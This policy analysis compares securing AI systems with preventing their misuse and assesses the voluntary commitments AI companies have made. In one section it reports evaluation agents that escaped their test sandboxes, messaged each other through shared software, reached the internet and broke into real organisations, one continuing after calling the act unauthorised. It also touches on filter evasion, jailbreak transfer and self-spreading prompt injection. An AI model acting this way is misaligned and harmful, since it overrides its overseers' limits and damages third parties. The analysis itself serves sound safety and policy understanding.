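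Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images. The tools sent requests through a relay that hid the activity. After gaining access, users still had to get past the service's content filters. When the filters rejected a celebrity's name, some users described the person instead. Microsoft alleges that the network created thousands of abusive images, many of them sexually explicit, misogynistic, violent or hateful.

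Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. A court let the company seize a website the group relied on. After the court unsealed the filings in January, members began blaming one another. Some sent tips to Microsoft's lawyers, and others posted the lawyers' personal details online. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The provenance marks Microsoft attaches to AI images had helped investigators trace the origin of many of the pictures.

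Neither kind of protection would have been enough alone. When Microsoft revoked one key, the group had others, and better filters would not have kept strangers out of the customers' accounts.

The theft of the keys probably made the lawsuit easier. Microsoft's claims include one under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law that deals largely with unauthorised access to computers. That law would have been harder to use against people who made the same pictures from accounts they had paid for.

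### Stolen weights and open weights

A provider can't cancel stolen model weights the way it can cancel a stolen access key. Its filters, monitoring and bans all depend on its own servers, so a thief who runs the model elsewhere escapes them. The stolen model still has its trained refusals, but the thief can remove them with further training. Nearly every other measure against misuse of a closed model therefore depends on securing its weights.

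Attackers don't need to steal an open-weight model because its weights are already public, but most of the measures that work on a hosted service don't work on it. The developer also can't withdraw a flawed version. When researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic could put a new classifier in front of the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but users can keep the old one.

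Preventing misuse then depends almost entirely on built-in safeguards, which work poorly against people who can alter the model. Vassilev and colleagues list removing a model's refusals as an established type of attack. They also report that methods for making a trained model "unlearn" harmful knowledge remain vulnerable, and that attackers have extracted knowledge the model had supposedly lost. The best results come from leaving the knowledge out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did in 2025, but this does little to prevent fraud.

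Open weights can also help people attack closed models. An attacker can run an automated search for jailbreaks on an open model, whose inner workings are visible, then try the results on a closed one. Vassilev and colleagues consider this feasible because some jailbreaks that work on one model also work on another.

Supporters of openness say it helps defenders, and an incident in July 2026 gave them a good example. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for anyone to download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events using leading commercial models over the internet. The analysis meant submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a security team from an attacker.

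The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. This also kept the log, including the passwords and keys in it, in-house. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it, but says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. However, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models.

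One case isn't enough to show whether openness does more good than harm. GLM-5.2 was just as available to attackers, and Hugging Face thought at the time that an unrestricted open-weight model might be running the agents. Tiered access could also have solved Hugging Face's problem. OpenAI admitted the company to its programme for trusted cyber defenders a few weeks after it needed the access. But small companies can't count on every provider approving them before an attack, and they can download an open-weight model without approval.

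### Hijacked agents

Prompt injection often harms the agent's own user, but a hijacked agent that can send messages or make payments can also harm people who have never used it. In the provider's records, the user would appear to be responsible. A filter on requests is unlikely to catch the attack because the user's request was innocent, and the agent's message may look like normal business correspondence.

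The harm could also spread from one agent to another. Suppose a hijacked assistant emails the same hidden instruction to 200 of its user's contacts. One contact in ten has an assistant that reads the message, and the instruction works on 1% of those assistants. Each hijacking then leads to 200 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.2 more on average, and the outbreak soon dies out. If the instruction works on 10%, each hijacking leads to two more on average, and the outbreak grows until somebody intervenes. So a company that makes its assistant harder to hijack also protects people who aren't its customers.

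Limiting what an agent may do best serves both security and misuse prevention. If the assistant could email only 20 people without asking, the average would fall back to 0.2 even at the 10% success rate. The limit would also slow down a customer who wanted to send scams, and the company wouldn't need to know whether an attacker or the customer was behind the emails.

### Where the two aims conflict

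Hugging Face's trouble with the commercial models was one kind of conflict, since safeguards against hackers hindered a security team. Monitoring creates another, because a provider has to store conversations to find misuse spread across many of them, and then has to protect what it stores. The flagged conversations may be the most tempting to a thief, because many are sensitive and the provider has already picked them out. Identity checks add personal documents to what a thief could take.

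Deleting conversations sooner leaves less for attackers to steal, but it makes misuse harder to detect. A provider that keeps conversations for 30 days can see at most a third of a project spread evenly over 90 days at any one time. Storing the data with the customer instead, as Anthropic's system for businesses does, avoids one enormous collection, but it relies on many companies to protect the data, some of which will be worse at it.

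Securing a system can also involve secrecy. Vassilev and colleagues write that publishing less about a system, returning less detail with each answer and capping the number of requests can make attacks harder, but they warn that such limits can hinder good uses. One such use is outside testing of safeguards. The tests of Anthropic's 2026 classifiers involved hundreds of thousands of attempts, which a strict cap would have prevented. A researcher who tries jailbreaks from an ordinary account also looks just like an offender and may lose the account, while an offender can simply buy another. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that transparency that helps people find a model's faults can also reveal its vulnerabilities to attackers.

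Similar arguments arise after an incident. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, but it gave only preliminary findings. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study.

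OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August, about five weeks after its first disclosure. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation the same day. Some delay was reasonable because the agents had used previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, and early details could have helped real attackers. Letting a few outsiders examine the evidence while the public waits is probably the best compromise, provided they are free to publish what they find.

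### When developers' own agents broke in

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. To measure the most they could do, it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests and used versions of the models that refused less often. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent had to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet.

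OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how these arrangements failed. Agents that were stuck found ways to use a shared piece of internal software to leave each other messages and reach the internet. They then looked for solutions on outside services. Over several days in July, they broke into Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and collected credentials. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the intrusion continued.

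Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents already had the hidden answer. Many continued anyway, because a published description of the test said the grading also checked how an agent had reached its answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

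Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's alert came three days later. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents passing messages and using the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July hadn't understood how significant that activity was.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

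In the most serious case, a model extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. It continued even after recognising that the company was real. Another model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. A third scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped on its own when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

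Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which training does not make the models behave as intended. That is fair for the open connection but less convincing for the model that recognised a real company and kept going. At first, outsiders had little evidence to judge by because Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts to protect the organisations. It promised to publish one with light redactions and was discussing letting METR review them all.

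Neither security nor misuse prevention was designed for such incidents. Nobody had stolen, poisoned or hijacked the models, so measures that keep outsiders away from them could not have helped. The developers had asked the models to hack, but only inside a test, and no user had asked for a break-in at a real company, so there was no user to vet or ban. The term "control incident", from the guidance by NIST, NSA and CISA, describes this much better than "attack" or "misuse".

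For Hugging Face, the break-in was simply a cyberattack, and its ordinary security could detect the intrusion without establishing who or what was behind it. Anyone who read its announcement on 16 July could reasonably have concluded that a criminal had misused AI. Only OpenAI had the information needed to correct that conclusion.

The incidents also show that work to prevent misuse can create a security risk. Developers test a model's hacking ability partly to decide which safeguards it needs, and they turn off the existing safeguards to measure that ability accurately. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. Without them, security depends almost entirely on keeping the test sealed, which both companies failed to do.

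OpenAI and Anthropic are responding with familiar security methods, used to contain a model rather than protect it. OpenAI is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and spending more computing power on monitoring the models' written reasoning. Anthropic plans to monitor its tests continuously and check its partners' systems more rigorously. It also thinks clearer instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have kept Claude from going online. Instructions are easy to add, but relying on them would be unwise because OpenAI's agents got around restrictions that were already in place.

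*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case of unauthorised access in September. A month later, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) reported that Anthropic's agents had meddled with government websites during testing. In mid-October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical, but *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had not discovered or disclosed them until months later.

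## Which of the two problems do the voluntary commitments cover?

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken. AI companies have made a number of these promises since 2023, some to governments and some to campaign groups, and governments have published guidance that companies are free to ignore. The promises and guidance cover both attacks and misuse. On attacks, companies promised some fairly specific precautions, such as limiting who can access a model's weights. On misuse, they mostly promised to look for dangers and report them, and only a few texts commit a company to preventing anything.

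| Text | Who agreed to it | Duties against attacks | Duties against misuse | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for secure AI development, November 2023 | 18 countries | Protect data, vet suppliers, test security before release | Monitor for abuse | Nobody |
| White House commitments, July and September 2023 | 7 companies, then 8 more | Protect unreleased weights | Test for dangerous abilities, share warnings, mark AI-made images and audio | Outside testers, and the companies' own reports |
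| Child-safety pledge, April 2024 | 10 companies at first | None | Clean training data, test models, keep abusive material off services | The companies' own yearly updates |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Protect unreleased weights | Keep severe risks below a limit the company sets | The companies' own reports; outside checks are optional |
| Coalition for Secure AI, July 2024 | Member companies | Develop guidance on theft, poisoning and prompt injection | Almost none | Nobody |
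| Pledge on image-based sexual abuse, September 2024 | 6 companies | None | Clean training data, test models | Nobody |
| British code on AI cyber security, January 2025 | The UK government | 13 principles | Very few | Nobody |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 companies and President Trump | None stated clearly | Monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | An auditor the company hires, and its board |
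| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies | Share alerts about serious incidents | The same | Outside testers "where appropriate" |

### Guidance on security

In November 2023 the United States, Britain and 16 other countries published 20 pages of guidelines for developing AI securely. According to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal, the countries agreed that companies should keep customers and the wider public safe from misuse. But most of the recommendations concern attacks, such as protecting data from tampering, vetting software suppliers and releasing models only after security testing. The main exception is the advice to monitor systems for abuse, which may reveal misuse by customers as well as intrusions.

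Reuters added that the guidelines left aside "thorny questions around the appropriate uses of AI", which limits how much they can do about misuse. A company has to settle which uses are acceptable before it can decide which requests to refuse, but it can check whether somebody has altered its training data without an opinion on what customers should be allowed to write.

Britain's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which the government published on 31 January 2025, has a similar focus. Its 13 principles follow an AI system through its life, from assessing threats and designing securely to installing updates and disposing of old data and models. A company that followed all 13 would be much harder to steal from or sabotage, but the code has no guidance on which customers to refuse. Companies don't sign the code, and only governments agreed to the 2023 guidelines, so neither is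 strictly a commitment by companies.

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies founded the Coalition for Secure AI in July 2024 to develop shared methods for securing AI. Its *OP Charter* ("OP" stands for "open project") is unusually explicit about its scope. The risks it covers include model theft, data poisoning, prompt injection and several techniques for extracting private information from a model. The topics it excludes include malware generation, phishing content, hateful or abusive content, misinformation and bias, which the founders grouped under "content safety".

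The coalition's scope roughly follows the distinction between attacks and misuse. Its work on supply chains applies when a criminal hides malware in a model that other people download, since it aims to establish who trained a model and whether anyone has tampered with it since. A customer asking a model to write the same malware is out of scope.

"Scaled abuse prevention" is harder to place than the other risks on the list because the charter doesn't define it. The name suggests misuse prevention, but the items around it are all attacks on AI systems. It probably means stopping people who exploit a service in bulk, for example through thousands of fake accounts. If so, the coalition could help a provider recognise a scam network by its traffic, but the scam messages themselves would be outside its scope.

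The coalition also set up a workstream on preparing defenders, meant to identify the investments they need to counter the offensive cyber abilities of current and future AI models. This workstream addresses misuse, but only by helping potential victims defend themselves, like the Thwart part of NIST's draft profile. The coalition has since added a workstream on the secure design of AI agents, which extends its focus on security to newer products.

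The exclusions are defensible, because the founders wanted to avoid duplicating the work of other industry groups, and engineers who specialise in supply chains are not obviously the right people to decide what counts as hateful content. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all members, investigate phishing elsewhere, but membership itself is no evidence that a company deals with misuse. Nor is it strong evidence of good security, because members agree to work on guidance together and the charter contains no promise to apply it.

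### The eight White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments drawn up with the Biden administration. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, accepted a slightly different version in September.

| Commitment | Problem it mainly concerns |
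|---|---|
| 1. Test models for dangers, using staff and outsiders | Misuse |
| 2. Share information about risks and attempts to get past safeguards | Misuse |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | Attacks |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | Both |
| 5. Help people recognise AI-made audio and images | Misuse |
| 6. Publish what models can and can't do | Both |
| 7. Research societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy | Mostly neither |
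| 8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | Mostly neither |

In the most detailed commitment, companies promised to red-team their models before major releases, which means having people deliberately attack them. The testers would give significant attention to whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to develop or use, and whether it helps people find and exploit software flaws. They would also examine what happens when a model controls physical systems, whether it can copy itself, and whether it discriminates.

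The companies promised to look for serious misuse, but not to take any particular action on what they found. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, pointed out that the commitments don't explain how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could discover that its model gives real help with a chemical weapon, publish a careful summary and release the model anyway without violating the wording of the commitments.

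Sharing information should help against offenders who move to another provider after a ban. The companies agreed to set up or join a forum for this, and five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum. The commitment covers attempts to get past safeguards as well as "trust and safety risks" in general, which include scammers who get what they ask for without bypassing any safeguards.

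Protecting model weights is the only one of the eight commitments that is purely about attacks on AI systems. It is also the most concrete. Companies must limit access to people whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and store and work with the weights in a suitably secure environment, all of which an auditor could check.

The duty covers only proprietary and unreleased weights, and Ee and O'Brien noticed that the companies agreed on no principles for deciding when to release weights. The lack of consensus is not surprising, since Meta had published some of its most advanced models and most of the other companies were more reluctant. It is still a large omission, because the decision to release weights may affect misuse more than any other.

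Rewards for reporting weaknesses can serve either purpose. The text gives "unsafe behaviors" as an example of a weakness, so under this commitment a company could pay for reports of jailbreaks as well as reports of flaws that expose customers' data.

The commitment to mark AI-made content is meant to counter deception, but it covers only audio and visual material. Ee and O'Brien warned that text-based disinformation campaigns could remain a concern, and so could phishing emails. The mark has to identify the service or model that made the content, but it need not identify the user. An investigator with a fake photograph would therefore learn which company to question, but not which user made the image.

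Public reports are the closest thing the commitments offer to a way of checking on companies. For each significant new model within scope, a company promised to publish its safety evaluations, the results of adversarial testing, and the uses for which the model is and isn't appropriate. It may leave out dangerous details, and it both chooses what to test and writes the report itself.

The last two commitments address attacks and misuse only marginally. The commitment to research societal risks includes a general promise to protect children and empower trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abusive users. The commitment to build beneficial AI mentions tools against cyber threats.

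On a literal reading, a company could keep all eight promises without refusing any requests or closing any accounts. That reading ignores the introduction, which describes a duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them. A company that tested for dangers and then ignored them would plainly violate the spirit of the agreement. But this duty is a general principle, and a breach of it is much harder to prove than a failure to restrict access to a file.

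The commitments also don't apply to every model. Where a commitment in the July 2023 version mentions particular models, it covers only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples given of that frontier include GPT-4, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every flagship model since then is covered. But if the frontier moves as the industry advances, only models more powerful than all earlier ones are covered, and a company could release a slightly weaker image generator without testing it.

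The September version, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead compares a new model with the same company's most advanced one. This suits companies that weren't at the frontier, because the July wording might never have applied to them. The September wording still leaves out a cheaper model that is weaker than the company's best. It also makes testing and information sharing subject to privacy law and contractual obligations, and limits attention to risks relevant to what the model can do and how people will use it.

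Either boundary suits some dangers better than others. It makes sense to look for new help with biological weapons in the most capable models, but a scammer doesn't need one of those to write polite emails in good English.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made commitments that went further. The companies included most of the large American developers, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, contains the full text.

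Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks, and the text sets out how the framework should work:

1. The company assesses the risks of a frontier model, including those from foreseeable misuse, before releasing it and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless something reduced it.
3. It explains which measures will keep the risk below each threshold.
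4. If no measures can do so, it does not develop or release the model.

The final step, which the White House commitments lacked, requires a company that finds an intolerable risk of misuse to reduce the risk or stop. The same scheme also covers security, since it mentions strong controls on unreleased weights as one way to keep risks down. The signers also reaffirmed all eight White House commitments, in shortened form, as current best practice.

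The value of the promise depends on the thresholds, which the companies set themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate". The text doesn't list any weapon or crime that every company must consider. One developer could set its threshold for intolerable cyber risk at a model that helps an amateur break into a small business, while another could set it at a model that can shut down a power grid without human help. Both would be keeping the promise, even though the extortion campaign linked to ShinyHunters might cross the first threshold and would fall well short of the second.

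The word "severe" has a similar effect. It fits a pandemic or an attack on a power grid, where one event does enormous damage, but fraud usually causes many small losses. A framework of this kind might never cover the dating apps where Claude played the profiles, because no single conversation looks severe and no threshold measures their combined harm. Under the text, a company may set a threshold for fraud but doesn't have to.

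Outsiders can check only to a limited extent whether companies keep the commitments. Companies agreed to be open about how they carry them out, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share the withheld details with trusted parties, such as the government of the country where they are headquartered. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to the framework, so a company could apparently comply by stating that no outsiders take part.

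### Pledges on sexual images

Two pledges from 2024 cover only misuse. In April, ten companies agreed to child-safety principles from All Tech Is Human and Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology against child sexual abuse. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI signed, as did Civitai, a site where people share image models, and Metaphysic, which makes synthetic video.

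The principles cover a model's whole life. While developing a model, companies should remove sexual images of children from the training data and report the images to the authorities. They should also keep ordinary pictures of children apart from adult sexual material, because an image model trained on both could combine them to produce an abusive image even if the data contained none. Companies should then test the model, keep abusive material off their services, assess models from other developers before hosting them, and avoid directing people to tools made for abuse.

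These duties are much closer to prevention than anything in the White House commitments. They are easier to write because hardly anyone defends sexual images of children, and companies don't have to weigh legitimate uses against harmful ones, as they must with questions about viruses. The signers promised to publish yearly progress updates, but they would again be reporting on themselves.

In September 2024 the White House announced a pledge on nonconsensual sexual images. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to source training data responsibly and protect it from these images. All except Common Crawl, which collects web pages and doesn't build models, also agreed to test their models to guard against generating such images, and to remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model".

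That condition reflects a real difficulty, because a nude picture of an adult may be legal and the file rarely shows whether the person agreed to it. A medical model might also need pictures of bodies. But the condition lets each company decide how much to remove. xAI, the company behind Grok, was not an original signer of either pledge, so neither covered it.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

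On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the newest American commitment, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, though both had accepted the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul ones. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, was at the meeting.

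The agreement is very short. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described a one-page pact that was deliberately light-touch, and the second page consists of signatures. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits for its frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment.
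- An internal team confirms that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts.

The commitments cover misuse through the controls, which have to address "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". Since the controls monitor the models' capabilities, this presumably means watching for models that could help with a cyberattack or a weapon. A company needs that information to prevent misuse, but the commitments require only monitoring in these areas. None of the four layers includes a promise to refuse dangerous requests, vet customers or close the accounts of people who cause harm.

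"Cybersecurity" could also mean protecting the company's own systems, but this is less likely because the word appears beside biological and chemical dangers. None of the four layers mentions model weights, poisoned data or hijacked agents. The Accord is therefore also a weak commitment to securing AI systems against attacks. It is weaker than the 2023 text, in which the companies at least promised to restrict access to the model weights.

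The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as worded in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this clause with the incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got out of their test environments, and the clause fits those incidents well.

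The clause fits misuse less well, because it isn't clear whose intentions count. When a criminal has an agent break into a company, the break-in is exactly what the user intended. If only the developer's intentions matter, the clause covers the criminal's attack, and the developer has to prevent it. If the user's intentions matter, the clause covers only agents that act on their own. The background favours the narrower reading, but a company that wanted to take the promise seriously could adopt the broader one. (A single syllable changes the sense here. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes the clause with "intended" in place of "unintended", which reverses it.)

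The Accord does not appear to have been written with malicious users in mind. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, covers the text from its opening declaration to its closing remarks on future laws and doesn't mention malicious users, fraud or sexual images. Trump did address misuse when he told reporters he believed frontier models would be used for good, "And when they're not, I believe we are going to nab them." According to Duball, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would do so. In effect, the companies monitor their models and the government pursues the people who misuse them, generally after the harm is done.

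The outside auditor is the Accord's main improvement on the White House and Seoul commitments, under which companies mostly reported on themselves. But the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to do. If a company has a working control for biological weapons and none for fraud, the auditor can give a favourable report without considering fraud. An auditor with a common standard could point out the missing control. The signers have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so auditors may eventually have one.

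The text had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadlines, with SpaceX in place of xAI, which it owns. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee.

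A company could hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to examine. This order is slightly odd, though an early start might usefully let the auditor influence the standards. No deadline applies to the audit itself, so a company could meet every date on the list and still have no finding from anyone outside it.

Compliance depends largely on reputation. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and the administration announced no means of enforcing it. He suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. The reports go to each company's own board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them. The signers accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

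### An unpublished framework and the Paris Call

Public evidence doesn't show which problem another American arrangement covers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier models, but three months later the administration had still not published it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which the advocacy group and its allies sent to the president on 9 September, asked for the framework's release and objected to a confidential process. Some test results should stay secret, but it is harder to see why the list of subjects under review should. Without that list, the public can't know whether the reviewers consider misuse, the security of the weights, or both.

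The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is public but general. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

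Either promise could apply to attacks or to misuse. An outside tester might try to steal the weights or get help with a virus, and an alert might concern a hijacked agent or a new kind of fraud. Which incidents are covered depends largely on what the signers count as serious. A theft of weights would surely qualify, but thousands of small frauds might not unless someone noticed they were connected.

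## Have companies kept their voluntary commitments?

Companies have disclosed more about their work against misuse than about their security. Several large developers have published tests for dangerous abilities, but few have described how they protect their model weights. Outsiders mostly can't tell whether the others are neglecting security or just keeping quiet about it. Compliance also varies a lot between companies. By the end of 2025, eight of the 20 companies that had accepted the Seoul commitments still hadn't published a proper safety framework. Four of the largest developers that did publish one have since weakened their promise to stop when a model is too dangerous.

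### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on the 2023 White House commitments. It scores the 15 original companies and Apple, which joined in July 2024. Because the eight commitments are loosely worded, the researchers turned 30 phrases from the text into yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to people whose jobs require it.

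Wang and colleagues searched what each company had published up to 31 December 2024, ignoring news reports and leaks. Two of the researchers independently scored every case, giving a 1 if the company's documents showed that it had done what the phrase describes and a 0 otherwise. They agreed on 363 of the 480 cases, or 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so this agreement is weaker than it sounds. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

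The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple came last with 4 (13%), although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores for the eight commitments varied just as widely.

| Commitment | Problem it mainly concerns | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | Misuse | 4 | 92% |
| Publish what models can and can't do | Both | 7 | 64% |
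| Research societal risks | Mostly neither | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | Misuse | 4 | 53% |
| Test models for dangers | Misuse | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | Mostly neither | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | Both | 2 | 34% |
| Protect unreleased weights | Attacks | 3 | 17% |

Protection of model weights scored lowest whether or not Palantir's marks are included. The study's tables give Palantir full marks, but its text lists the company among eleven that scored zero. With Palantir's marks included, the average is 23%. The conference version by Wang and colleagues also gives 23%, but its abstract still gives 17%.

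The misuse scores are partly inflated. Companies that make no audio or image models got full credit for marking such content, while the companies that do make them averaged about 84%. Every company also got a point for information sharing because it belonged to a government-run consortium. Without that point, the information-sharing average falls from 53% to about 38%.

Testing for dangers is probably the fairest comparison with weight protection, since it also has three indicators and no automatic points. Companies earned 17 of 48 points for testing, and 8 of 48 for protecting weights if Palantir gets none. Even on testing, only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had covered all the dangers on the White House's list.

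### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that says nothing about a security measure gets the same score as one that doesn't have it. Anthropic, for example, probably doesn't let all its staff copy its model weights, but it got no point for limiting access to them. Its policy described tools for managing access but didn't specifically say that they restricted access to the weights.

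This affects security more than misuse. Companies have an obvious reason to publicise their tests for dangerous abilities, and a good reason not to tell thieves how they guard their models. Except for the one on public reporting, the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence. The gap between 17 points and 8 could therefore come largely from what companies choose to disclose. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, so the others could probably say more without helping an attacker. For example, Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments with access controls.

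Some zeros are also less worrying than others, because a few of the signatories hardly develop models and have few weights to protect.

The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company gets a 1 for describing a measure, whether or not the measure works. Security also has very little effect on the overall score. Only three of the 30 indicators concern model weights, so a company could score 90% without showing that it protects them at all.

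The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything, because that would require knowing what the companies would have done without them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which large developers share information, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged about 40%. But the members are big companies that had their own reasons to test their models and publish the results.

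The companies' own accounts of their progress aren't a good substitute. Meta counted its public reports on its models as information sharing, but the researchers gave points only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce claimed credit for rewarding people who report software flaws, without saying that the scheme covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better by publishing a page listing each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken, which at least lets outsiders check the claims.

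### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

Part of the Seoul promise is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. Later that month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

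Four more companies had joined by the end of 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks. They came from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Seoul summit can't have prompted all twelve, because companies began publishing such documents in September 2023, eight months before the summit.

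METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight companies that failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese signatories.

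The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, found no published framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai), two years after both had promised one. The frameworks would have covered both misuse and the security of model weights.

### What the frameworks say

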